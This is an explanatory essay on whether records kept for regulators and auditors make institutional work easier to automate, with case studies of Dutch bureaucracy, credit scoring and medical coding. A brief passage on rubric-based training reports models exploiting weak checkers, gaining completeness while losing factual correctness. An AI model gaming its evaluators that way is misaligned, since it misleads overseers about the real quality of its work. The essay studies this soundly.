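# Does Making Institutions Legible for Oversight Also Make Them Easier to Automate?

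## The question and the terms it uses

Banks, hospitals and government agencies all work under oversight, meaning that a regulator, court, auditor or legislature checks their decisions and can correct them. To make this possible, overseers usually ask an institution to decide similar cases in a similar way and to record how it did so. Automation, in which a machine takes over a task that people did, depends on much the same material. A programmer wants inputs with fixed meanings, written rules, and past cases on which to test the program. It is therefore plausible that whatever makes an institution easier to check also makes its staff easier to replace with machines.

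In an invented example, a baker asks her local bank for $12,000 to refit her shop. The branch officer has known her for fifteen years. He knows she fell behind on an earlier loan the year her husband was ill, but repaid all of it. He approves the new loan and writes "good character" in the file. A year later, an examiner from the banking regulator finds in the file a name, a sum, a signature and those two words. The examiner can ask the officer for his reasons, but has nothing to check the answer against, and cannot tell whether a stranger with the same takings would have got the same loan.

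Now suppose she applies to a bank that uses a form with fields for income, debts, years in business and late payments. Each answer earns points, and the bank lends to anyone above a set total. The form has no field for a husband's illness, so she may well be turned down. But the examiner can add up the points again, check whether the bank treated applicants with the same total alike, and list each override, meaning each time an officer departed from the score's recommendation. This gives the examiner much more information about how the bank makes loans, although less about the baker.

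That second file also contains nearly everything a programmer would need to replace the officer, as the history of credit scoring confirms. But the example doesn't establish why the bank adopted the form. An examiner may have insisted on it, or forms may just cost less than officers who know everybody.

### Legibility, and who is looking

The form adds legibility, which is the degree to which an outsider can see what an institution does because the institution has put its work into standard categories and records. *Seeing Like a State* (James C. Scott, 1998) popularized the term in a study of how governments arranged their populations so that officials could tax and conscript them. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers all served this purpose. Scott describes how officials create standardized facts by fixing a common unit, classifying each case by it, and then adding up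 the cases to learn something new, such as the number of farms of a given size. The baker goes through the same process when she becomes one of the applicants with 61 points.

Scott distinguishes the capacity that legibility gives a state from the purpose the state uses it for. In 1941 the statistics office of Amsterdam, then under Nazi occupation, used an unusually complete population register to map the city's Jewish residents, with each dot representing ten people. The map guided the round-ups that led to the deportation of some 65,000 people. The occupiers chose that purpose, and Scott notes that the same capacity could in principle have been used to feed those people. Similarly, good records can make automation possible without giving anyone a reason to automate.

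"Legibility implies a viewer," Scott writes, and his viewer is mostly the state looking at its citizens. An overseer looks at the institution instead. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses the word in this second sense. Because executives, legislatures and courts cannot watch every administrative act, they rely on rules, documentation and review to make officials' conduct visible. The loan form is useful to both kinds of viewer, since the bank uses it to assess the baker and the examiner can use it to review the bank. But an agency can hold a thick file on every citizen while nobody outside can tell how it reaches its decisions. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, points out that much of the opacity of American government is legal and deliberate. For example, American courts have long declined to second-guess an agency's choice of whom to pursue. The suspicion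 about automation concerns how legible institutions are to their overseers. Data about citizens are relevant as an input, because a machine that decides on loans needs data about borrowers.

The form combines two properties, standardization and auditability. Standardization means requiring the same inputs, categories and steps in every case. Auditability means leaving records from which someone can later check a decision. A bank could make its officers write a page of free prose about every loan, which would be auditable but hardly standardized. A clerk who works through a fixed checklist and then throws it away follows a standardized process but leaves no record to audit. The difference used to matter a lot for automation, because conventional software needs the checklist and can do little with the prose. Language models can interpret and summarize text across many cases, as Peterson notes,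 so files of ordinary prose may now be enough for a machine to work from. Peterson worries about increasing both properties together. In a formal model of government AI, once controls deter blatant violations, doing so can help a later government with bad intentions learn exactly what passes review.

Standardizing a job normally involves codification, which means turning judgment or custom into written rules that another person or a machine can follow. Codification narrows discretion, an official's authority to choose between outcomes that the rules leave open. Scott gives a reason to doubt that written rules ever capture a whole job. In a work-to-rule strike, employees follow the rulebook exactly and production nearly stops, because it depended on improvisations that nobody had written down. An institution may therefore look easier to automate from its records than it is.

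### Why institutions submit to numbers and audits

Professionals rarely choose to replace their judgment with a rule. Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued in 2020), traces quantitative rigor to political and social pressure, and finds that it takes hold where experts are too weak or too distrusted for their word to be enough. *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* gives the clearest example. Early in the twentieth century, people generally accepted the Army Corps of Engineers' figures for water projects on the Corps's authority, and the Corps had little need for standard methods. Around 1940, powerful utility companies and railroads began to contest the figures bitterly. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, presents the impersonal rules of calculation that developed in such agencies as an adaptation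 to this kind of pressure.

Porter comes close to the subject of automation in *The Greatest Number*, a conversation with Adam Florin that began in 2017. Porter says that accountants and public engineers would have made adjustments and exceptions if left to themselves, but when skeptical outsiders were watching, they felt obliged "to render decision-making as automatic as possible". The engineers still did the calculations themselves, without machines. Porter documents the first half of the suspected process, in which distrust pushes experts toward rules that leave them little to decide. Someone still has to show that machines then took over the decisions.

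Porter also thinks the outsiders had a point. Officials who hand out welfare by their own sense of need may favor people close to them, and people whom others see as different do worst. Rules prevent special treatment. Likewise, the baker's friend at the branch may favor the baker over an applicant he has never met.

In *The Audit Society* (1999), Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics (LSE), traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that audits impose their own values on the organizations that undergo them. According to the LSE's summary of the research, organizations adopted quantitative performance measures to become auditable. In an interview about their book *Audit Culture*, Shore and Wright (2026) describe British schools, universities and charities producing paper trails and minutes for external inspectors. Shore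 and Wright found their own attention shifting toward whatever the auditors measured and away from teaching, research and the care of students.

Power later looked for the mechanism in the audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what in a case. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that keeping such a trail disposes people to produce more of the same, which may add value as well as subvert it. If staff adapt their work to what the record can hold, the record describes the work better, and a machine that learns from it misses less. But keeping records takes labor, and an institution that hires people to do it for its auditors becomes more legible while also adding staff.

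### The claim, its rivals and the evidence that could decide between them

People who link oversight to automation may be making a strong, moderate or weak claim. The strong claim is that oversight mandates cause automation, so people would still be doing the work if no regulator or court had demanded standard decisions and records. The moderate claim is that automation would have happened anyway, but the mandates brought it sooner because institutions had already done the tedious work of defining categories and filling them in. The weak claim is only that mandates and automation occur in the same places, because large institutions that handle money or rights attract both regulators and software vendors, though one does not necessarily attract the other.

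In one rival account, automation creates the demand for records. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, observed that when an office automates one step of a process, it has to standardize the steps before it. If a computer is to print the decision letters, someone must first define the types of decision. The office then knows which facts it needs and can fix the form that collects them. Peterson describes something similar with current AI. Because a language model's output is uncertain and hard to defend on its own terms, governments that want to use one have to add thresholds, exception rules and logs. Someone who saw only the finished process might easily suppose that the documents had come before the automation.

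The other rival explanation is scale and cost. An organization with a million similar cases has the same reason to standardize them as to automate them, whether or not anyone is checking. Scott concedes that large-scale capitalism is as much a force for uniformity as the state, with the difference that for capitalists "simplification must pay". On this account, the loan form and the loan software both save money on branch officers, and the examiner finds the form convenient but isn't the reason it exists.

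The order of events is the easiest evidence to get. A mandate cannot have caused an institution to adopt a machine that was already running when the mandate took effect. But order is more useful for ruling out a cause than for proving one. A mandate that came first may have had nothing to do with what followed, and institutions sometimes standardize early because they expect either a rule or a computer.

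The data that the software uses is more telling evidence. If lending software uses fields that banks did not collect until a regulator required them, then the mandate contributed to the automation. If the software uses data that the bank gathered for its own purposes, the case that the mandate contributed is considerably weaker. Even software built entirely on mandated records might have been built with other data instead, so this evidence alone cannot establish the strong version of the claim.

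Judging a mandate's effect on automation requires comparing the regulated work with similar work that had no mandate. If the unregulated work was automated just as early, the mandate probably had little effect. If it was automated a decade later, the mandate plausibly sped things up, and if people still do it, the strong version of the claim starts to look credible. Good comparisons are scarce because unregulated work tends to differ in volume and in how serious a mistake is, and either difference could explain why one kind of work was automated sooner.

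### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

Bovens and Zouridis give the best-known account of how an office moves from personal judgment to full automation, in which no person acts on the individual case. They start with the street-level bureaucrat, political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has real discretion over what they get. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases, but through a computer that structures the file and increasingly proposes the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer itself decides routine cases, and people either build the system or deal with complaints about it.

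| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Registers data | Assesses cases | Executes and controls the process, communicates with citizens |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for those who execute it |

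Their main example is Dutch student grants, which began much as the baker's loan did. Officials knew most of their students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education. In the mid-1960s officials began using computers to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s the officer could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, a very limited form of human review. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the whole assessment in detail, and from then on staff typed in forms and the computer decided. From about 1996 students increasingly entered the data themselves, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too.

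The order of events fits poorly with the strong version of the claim. The detailed statute arrived some twenty years after the first computers and, according to Bovens and Zouridis, formally confirmed a change that had largely happened already. Outside checks had not prepared the work for automation either. The ministry regarded a grant as a favor more than a right, and what limits the officers faced came from superiors who had to sign off on their decisions. Bovens and Zouridis point to the growing number of applicants and the momentum of computerization itself, an explanation that combines the two rival accounts.

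Until 1990, Dutch speeding fines fell under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and if the driver didn't pay, a judge could hear the case and weigh the circumstances. In 1990 the legislature moved these offenses into administrative law, and a large information system came into service at the same time. Cameras now recorded the offense, and a central agency sent out a fixed fine with no human involvement. Drivers could no longer get a reduction by proving that a road sign had been missing. The legal change standardized the decisions that were being automated, but it also reduced outside scrutiny of each one by removing the judge from ordinary cases.

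The moderate version is better supported, because Bovens and Zouridis think the legal setting matters. Statutes in if/then form translate more readily into decision trees than statutes that tell an official to weigh several interests. A legal culture that prizes certainty and equal treatment produces more if/then statutes, and Dutch courts and legislators used those principles to restrain officials for much of the twentieth century. But Bovens and Zouridis say automation also requires a large, centralized organization and a coalition of lawyers and system designers backed by efficiency-minded managers. They add that new systems prompt more formal rules, which prompt more systems. Which appears to have come first can therefore depend on the year in which a historian starts.

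Bovens and Zouridis confined the argument to what they call decision-making factories, agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and left open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) extended the argument to organizations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

Even in the factories, discretion remained, but it moved to the people who turn statutes into software, since they have to decide what a vague term means before the program can run. The designers of the student-finance system had to decide how the travel-expense rules would work, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. To catch such a choice, an overseer would have had to examine the program's design, because no officer had made that choice in any student's file.

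## Why work that can be checked is easier to automate

The designers of the Dutch student-finance system had to write down in advance what the computer should do in every case. With much of today's AI, developers instead give a program examples, or a way of scoring its answers, and the program adjusts until its answers score well. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* gives the rule of thumb that older software easily automates what people can specify, while AI easily automates what they can verify. The rule draws on a statement by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog. Karpathy thinks the best predictor of AI's success at a job is whether someone can check the results, because then the program can practice. To practice, it must be able to start over, make many attempts efficiently and get a reward for the good ones.

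Courts and regulators want to check results too. The records an institution keeps for them can supply a machine's inputs, training examples and optimization target. The institution can also use these records to defend the machine's decisions when someone challenges them.

### Inputs, examples, targets and a defense

A program can compare the baker with other applicants only if the same facts about each of them appear in the same place in each file. If a regulator makes every bank use a form like the one in the baker's second application, a software company can write one program that reads all the banks' files. Without that rule, anyone who wanted to automate lending would first have to pay to collect the facts and put them in a standard format.

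A program can learn from the bank's accumulated forms without anyone writing down the officers' reasons. If it is trained on records of approvals and refusals, it learns to imitate the officers, including any favoritism. If it is trained on repayment records, it learns to predict who repays, although the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have done so.

Medical coding is an example. After a hospital stay, a coder reads the discharge summary and picks the matching billing codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), whose current American version has more than 70,000. In *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce these codes from the text, using summaries from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the codes on file for each patient.

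In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed program computes the score, for instance by comparing an answer with a known solution. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) attributes the method's rise to its large-scale use in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says the method is appealing because the program scores consistently, costs almost nothing to run and can't be swayed by flattery. But this protection lasts only as long as the score matches the real goal, and the method works only for tasks with answers a program can check.

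Suppose a patient's file lists four codes and the model proposes five, three of which match. Its precision is 3/5 and its recall is 3/4. Wang and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 ÷ (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The model answers the same case several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the hospital's coder made a mistake, training rewards the model for repeating it.

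The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, generalizes from such cases to a law that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is most verifiable when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and when a check takes seconds, works on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and ranks solutions instead of just passing or failing them. Wei adds that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance. An institution that records the correct result of every case for its auditors is preparing such a key, even if unintentionally. "Law" may be too strong a word, because Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the popular benchmarks, and by Wei's account a benchmark has to be easy to check to become popular.

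When a task has no single right answer, developers can use written criteria instead of an answer key. They list the criteria in a rubric, and another model judges each one separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended questions. *CAPE* (2025) proposes training models on written policies that people can audit and reuse. For example, a developer would write a hospital's policy on approved drugs once, instead of writing 10,000 reference answers. An institution that has to publish its criteria has already done part of the work of writing them for a model.

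Records remain useful once the program is running. If the baker complains, the bank has to tell the regulator why the program refused her. With a log of the data the program received, the version that ran, the score it gave and the person who reviewed it, the bank can explain the decision much as it would explain an officer's. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) applies this idea to medical bills, combining fixed rules with evidence copied word for word and a system that abstains by default. Without such a log, a cautious bank might keep its officers even where a program would be cheaper, because an officer can explain a decision.

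### A model with two costs

Catalini, Wu and Zhang (2025) argued in *What Gets Measured, AI Will Automate*, published in the *Harvard Business Review*, that measurable tasks were at risk, while judgment and the ability to navigate uncertainty would remain human advantages. Catalini, Hui and Wu (February 2026) turned the idea into a formal model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* and were less sure of those advantages. They expect machines to take over much of human judgment as data come to capture experts' experience. Wu's slides for a California town hall, *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (2026), contrast this with the older view that automation takes routine work while education and complexity protect a job.

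In the model, a machine takes over a task when the cost of having it do the work falls below the human wage. People can safely oversee the machine when the cost of verifying its output falls below the verification budget, meaning the most that anyone will pay for the check. In words, the two costs are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

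Complexity here is roughly how much someone would have to measure to get the task right. Knowledge includes public information and what a firm has in its own files. Feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture investment.

Files on how experts handled past cases lower the cost to automate by adding to the firm's knowledge. Audited logs and archives of outcomes lower the cost to verify by shortening the feedback delay. Catalini and colleagues also describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts who oversee machines leave behind corrections, code reviews and audit logs that later help to train their replacements. They treat this as an extension outside the core equations. A regulator can also influence the budget for verification, since a firm that is liable for its mistakes will pay more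 to catch them.

Two measures summarize the position across all tasks. Agent measurability is the share of tasks that a machine can do for less than the human wage. Human measurability is the share whose results people can verify within the budget. The measurability gap is agent measurability minus human measurability. Each task falls into one of four regimes:

| | Verification costs less than the budget | Verification costs more than the budget |
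|---|---|---|
| **Machine costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Machine costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

The gap is a net figure, so it can understate the risk. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, machines can cheaply do 60 and people can affordably verify 60, but only 40 tasks are in both groups. The gap is zero, yet machines will do 20 tasks that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues recognize this and treat the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone as the real source of danger.

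The first formula does not depend directly on how much it costs a person to check the output. A firm that can save on wages has a reason to use the machine even when checking is expensive, and Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push many firms to do so. Checkable work is easier to automate only because checking produces data, or because developers can turn the check into a training reward. The model does not estimate how large these effects are. It takes the wage and the budget as given, and its results follow from assumptions about how the costs change.

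Verification can also fall behind even when each check is affordable. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan 2026) models a fixed supply of experts facing a growing volume of output. If a program can check a fifth of the output and the experts have time for half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked. If the volume doubles, the share drops to 40 percent. As output grows, the share stays at 100 percent only if a program can do all the checking. Gan's employment data show little sign of an AI effect so far. White-collar occupations that lean toward producing work rather than judging it have grown more slowly since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022.

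### What a record-keeping mandate does to the costs

Suppose each loan decision costs a bank $12 in an officer's time. A machine would cost $15 per decision, including $6 to collect facts about the applicant and code them into fixed categories, so the bank keeps the officer. Checking whether a decision was right would cost $5, but the bank has budgeted only $3 for this, so the decision falls in the Pure Tacit Zone.

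A regulator now orders banks to collect and code those facts for every loan and to record how the loan turned out. The bank has to spend the $6 whether an officer or the machine decides. Beyond that, an officer costs $12 and the machine $9, so the bank switches to the machine. The same records cut the cost of an audit from $5 to $2, which is within the budget, and the decision moves to the Safe Industrial Zone.

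Before the mandate, the bank paid $12 per decision. It now pays $18 if it keeps the officer or $15 if it uses the machine, so automation avoids half of the increase. The mandate made human decisions more expensive but didn't lower the machine's total cost. The switch to the machine also assumes that the coded facts save the officer no time. If they save more than $3 worth per decision, the officer adds less to the cost than the machine's $9 and keeps the work.

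The outcome is worse if the records prove only that someone followed the procedure: the form is complete, the credit check ran and a second person signed. An auditor can confirm all this for $2, but finding out whether the bank should have made the loan still costs $5.

| | No mandate | Records show whether the decision was right | Records show only that staff followed procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
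| Officer's added cost | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| Machine's added cost | $15 | $9 | $9 |
| Cost to verify the decision | $5 | $2 | $5 |
| Verification budget | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| Regime | Pure Tacit | Safe Industrial | Runaway Risk |

The bank can automate the work under either kind of record, because both save it the same amount on data. Outsiders may not notice the difference, since the bank pays for and passes a $2 audit in both cases. Catalini and colleagues include the cost of checking the process, such as which model ran and on what data, in the cost to verify. Proving those things cheaply makes a task safe only if they were the expensive part to verify. In lending, the expensive part is usually establishing whether the borrower was a good risk.

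Training against a checklist can widen the difference. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on written criteria in medicine and science improved mainly in completeness, while their factual correctness fell.

### Process mining

Computer systems produce huge numbers of procedural records. Whenever someone opens, changes or approves a file, the system can add a line to an event log with the case number, the action and the time. Process mining reconstructs the workflow from these lines. For the bank's loans, the software would group the lines by application, sort them by time and count how often one action follows another. The resulting map might show that most applications go from intake to credit check to approval, while a few skip the credit check. *How active learning and process mining can act as Continuous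 Auditing catalyst* stresses that the method uncovers real processes rather than assumed ones.

Auditors took an early interest in process mining. In *Auditing 2.0* (2010), van der Aalst, van Hee and two colleagues proposed using it to check whether a business stays within the limits set by managers and governments. One of the four worked at the accounting firm Deloitte. Fluxicon's *Supercharge Your Auditing Practice with Process Mining* (2013), a software vendor's conference page, describes how Youri Soons used the method at the Dutch National Auditing Service. Auditors there could test every case instead of a sample, looking for skipped steps or breaches of the rule that different people must handle different stages. They then focused on the exceptions.

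A map of the usual steps in a process helps auditors find departures from them, and it can also guide a machine in carrying them out. In *From Event Logs to Governed Action*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers turn event logs into guidance for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks themselves. They also propose rules on what an agent may do and tests in which asking a person or refusing to act can be the right answer. The paper sets out a research agenda, so it gives no evidence yet that agents trained this way do the work well.

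An event log may record that an officer approved a loan at 2:32 p.m. but not why. A developer can use the log to learn how files move between desks and automate that process. To automate the approval itself, the developer needs the facts the officer considered and preferably the outcome of the loan.

### Whether language models still need the forms

The main objection to this account follows from Peterson's point about language models. If they can work from ordinary prose, a developer may no longer need a regulator to make everyone record facts in a standard format. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) uses language models to turn ordinary text into structured event logs. Catalini and colleagues likewise expect AI to keep turning unstructured material into data. If they are right, the rival account, in which automation comes before the records,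 becomes more plausible.

Medical coding is a good test because the input is already free text. Wang and colleagues gave discharge summaries to two small language models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, and asked them for the codes without first training them on the task. On the full set of codes, the best F1 score was 5.7 percent. PLM-ICD, an older system trained on past summaries and their codes, reached 59.7 percent. On just the 50 most common codes, the scores were 18.2 and 68.1 percent. Language models became competitive once Wang and colleagues trained them on past cases too. Most of the improvement came from training them to imitate the codes on file, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

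So the models could work from unstructured notes, but they needed many recorded answers in a standard code. But the leading models of 2026 may need much less training on past cases, because they are far larger and more capable than the two in these prompting trials.

Other results from medicine suggest that checkable answers still matter. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* cites findings that general-purpose models used alone often give imprecise or invented codes. It also describes a randomized trial in Scandinavia in which a coding assistant cut the median time for longer texts by 46 percent without a significant gain in accuracy. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes radiology systems that write free-text reports. One is rewarded when the body parts, abnormalities and measurements in its report match the evidence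 on file, so the wording can vary, but developers still need evidence to check the report against.

It is less clear how good that evidence must be. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training tolerates erroneous rewards, which would let developers manage with patchier records. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that models increasingly exploited weak checkers during training, and that better checkers reduced the problem without ending it. The answer may depend on whether the errors are random or ones a model can learn to exploit.

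The objection is strongest against rules that only set the layout of a file. It is weaker against rules that make an institution record its reasons, its final answer or what happened afterwards. A language model can read the baker's whole file, but if the officer wrote only "good character", the file won't mention her husband's illness or the loan she repaid.

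## Consumer credit in the United States: anti-discrimination law and credit scoring

American lenders once kept many files like the baker's. Department stores set up credit offices whose staff interviewed applicants, inspected their neighborhoods and asked local shopkeepers about them. Staff noted whether an applicant looked "shifty" or "flashy", according to research cited in *'Lending by numbers'* (Marron, 2007). They also kept updated records of each customer's wealth and circumstances, and refused credit to people whose character seemed doubtful.

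Retailers began to standardize this work long before Congress took up credit discrimination. In the 1920s and 1930s, stores introduced permanent customer numbers, a single file for each customer and codes for sorting customers into categories. Mail-order firms such as Sears, Roebuck stopped paying local attorneys to judge an applicant's character and sent out questionnaires instead. The oversight came from the firm's own management, which needed to see what the credit office was doing.

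In 1941 David Durand, working for the National Bureau of Economic Research, examined old loans from banks and finance companies to find which facts about applicants distinguished those who repaid from those who didn't. Durand used discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher had developed to tell varieties of iris apart by their measurements, and turned the results into numerical rules for judging new applicants. Later researchers did the same with other lenders' records and estimated that scoring would have cut the number of bad loans by between 7 and 24 percent.

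Rona-Tas explains in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that banks showed little interest in credit scoring, partly because the calculations were so laborious without computers. In 1956 the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair Isaac, the company behind today's FICO scores. Two years later they wrote to the 50 biggest American lenders offering credit scoring, and only one replied. Their early customers in the 1960s included big retailers that had already computerized their inventory and billing. According to *What Lenders See*, Poon's (2012) history of the Fair Isaac scorecard, Montgomery Ward signed a contract in 1960 and eventually used 26 scorecards for different parts of the country. So lenders had been using scoring commercially for more than a decade before Congress passed the law that supposedly encouraged it.

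### How a scorecard works

To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a sample of the lender's old applications and divides them into accounts that turned out well and accounts that turned out badly. An answer earns more points the more strongly it is associated with the good accounts. In an example Montgomery Ward gave Congress, which Poon quotes, home ownership would be a useful question if 90 percent of good accounts but only 20 percent of bad ones belonged to homeowners, while sex would be useless if 60 percent of both groups were men. The analyst sets the points for all the questions together so that applicants aren't rewarded twice for the same thing. For example, people who have been in business for a long time also tend to earn more.

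An invented scorecard for the baker's loan might look like this:

| Question | Fewest points | Middle | Most points | The baker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years in business | Under 2: 5 | 2 to 9: 14 | 10 or more: 22 | 22 |
| Yearly income | Under $40,000: 6 | $40,000 to $80,000: 18 | Over $80,000: 25 | 18 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 40%: 4 | 20% to 40%: 13 | Under 20%: 21 | 13 |
| Late payments on past loans | 3 or more: 8 | 1 or 2: 19 | None: 30 | 8 |
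| **Total** | | | | **61** |

The bank then has to choose a cutoff. Suppose it earns $600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $9,000 on one that the borrower doesn't. It needs 15 good loans to cover each bad one. If 15 past borrowers with 65 points repaid for every one who defaulted, and those with lower scores did worse, the bank sets the cutoff at 65 and refuses the baker. Among past borrowers with 61 points, 12 may have repaid for every one who defaulted, or about 92 percent. The bank still turns away all applicants with that score because it can't tell which of them will default.

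Lenders have no repayment records for applicants they refuse, which can mislead an analyst. Poon describes an executive at Household Finance, a large consumer lender, who believed that Black customers repaid less reliably than white ones. Isaac built scorecards with and without race and got the same results, which settled the argument. But Poon points out that Household might have been accepting only the Black applicants who most resembled its reliable white customers. The comparison couldn't show how reliably the applicants Household had refused would have repaid.

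### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and also protected people who had exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Lenders could still set their own standards of creditworthiness. The immediate effect was to remove information from scorecards, the opposite of requiring banks to collect facts a machine can use.

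Fair Isaac and its customers opposed the bans. They argued that lenders using a scorecard never refuse anyone because of a single characteristic, and that a scorecard should include any fact that the data show predicts repayment. When a senator asked in 1978 whether lenders should be allowed to consider race, Fair said yes. He suggested that if Congress wanted more loans to go to a particular group, it should set a target and leave the scorecards alone. Many banks, however, disliked scoring. Rona-Tas quotes an industry representative who warned at the 1974 hearings that formal criteria would "freeze" lending and take away the lender's choice.

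The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to implement the Act. The regulation defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants "mechanically, based on key attributes" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). It gives special status to systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", which must, among other things, be based on representative samples of past applicants. It classes every other method as judgmental.

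Marron argues that the Act and Regulation B gave scoring official approval as an objective method, and gave lenders two practical reasons to adopt it. A lender accused of discrimination could show that it had applied the same formula to everyone, and could produce an audit trail of how it had reached the decision. An officer who had written "good character" in one file and nothing in another would have found those decisions much harder to defend in court. Porter similarly describes experts who turn to numbers once outsiders stop trusting their word.

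Poon tested this argument against the congressional hearings, the trade press and interviews with people who had worked at Fair Isaac, and rejected the part about official approval. In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance praised scoring but declined to recommend making it compulsory, because small lenders couldn't afford it. Congress then refused to exempt scorecards from the bans, since it considered them as capable of discrimination as any other method. The US Commission on Civil Rights said lenders shouldn't use statistical findings to judge applicants at all. But it also asked lenders to apply objective criteria consistently, which a scorecard makes easy.

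Poon does agree with Marron that the law made scoring more attractive. Regulation B borrowed an "effects test" from employment law, under which a practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it hurt a protected group and the lender couldn't show it was related to creditworthiness. Lenders with scorecards already had statistics they could use in their defense. In 1976 the magazine of the American Bankers Association advised banks that made many consumer loans to start scoring "fast, and well". Robert Sanderson, a longtime Fair Isaac employee, told Poon that the Act "forced a number of lenders who hadn't really accepted credit scoring" to adopt it so they could prove they were consistent.

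The Equal Credit Opportunity Act made loan officers more expensive to use, because a lender that relied on their personal judgment now risked a lawsuit, whereas the record-keeping mandate described earlier made machines relatively cheaper. Poon concludes that lenders came to treat the price of a scorecard, which had deterred many of them, as a necessary business expense.

It is hard to say how many lenders the law persuaded. Fair testified in 1978 that scoring helped decide 20 to 30 percent of credit applications, and Marron cites a figure of 82 percent of banks using scoring by 1990. These numbers don't give a growth rate, because one is a share of applications and the other a share of banks, and neither source has a matching figure from before the Act. Sanderson was recalling events from about thirty years earlier and worked for the company that sold the scorecards. The bankers' magazine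 is better evidence because it shows what lenders' own trade association was telling them at the time.

### Overrides and the Deposit Guaranty case

A bank that uses a scorecard can still let its officers override it, but each override leaves a record that an examiner can question. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave lenders a reason to allow fewer overrides. In a bulletin on scoring, which Poon quotes, the OCC explained that if a bank relies only on scores, two applicants with different scores are not "similarly situated", so the bank may treat them differently. The OCC also told banks that its examiners would look closely at overrides.

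In January of that year the OCC had begun to examine Deposit Guaranty National Bank, which operated in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. The bank scored about two-thirds of its applications for home improvement loans, but its loan officers had wide freedom to override the scores. They could refuse an applicant who had passed (a high-side override) or approve one who had failed (a low-side override). The Justice Department's *Complaint* alleged that the officers applied inconsistent criteria, documented them poorly and treated Black applicants less favorably than white applicants in similar circumstances.

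From 1995 through 1997, the bank refused 493 of 5,513 applications from white people (8.9 percent) and 830 of 2,597 from Black people (32.0 percent). These figures include loans the bank didn't score and don't account for differences in credit history. The OCC's analysis controlled for the bank's other lending criteria and found that Black applicants for scored loans were at least three times as likely to be rejected as similar white applicants. The bank denied discriminating and said there were legitimate reasons for the gap. It settled in September 1999, so the evidence never went to trial.

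The case against Deposit Guaranty National Bank was the Justice Department's first discrimination case about lending decisions based partly on credit scores, according to the department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999). The government limited its case to the scored loans. Scores probably made the case easier to build, because they gave investigators a standard for judging each officer's decision. An officer who refused only one of two applicants with passing scores needed a reason.

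Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the bank put $3 million into a fund for rejected Black applicants, based on an estimate of $12,000 for each refused application. While the agreement lasted, branch officers could no longer use subjective discretion to decide home improvement loans. A central office would decide them instead, with a limit on the percentage of overrides, and only a few senior people could make certain kinds of override. The Justice Department's *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (2000) calls this an "objective underwriting system" and says the bank agreed to use it at all of Deposit Guaranty's former branches. It also mentions another open investigation into overrides, so other lenders had reason to worry about their own overrides.

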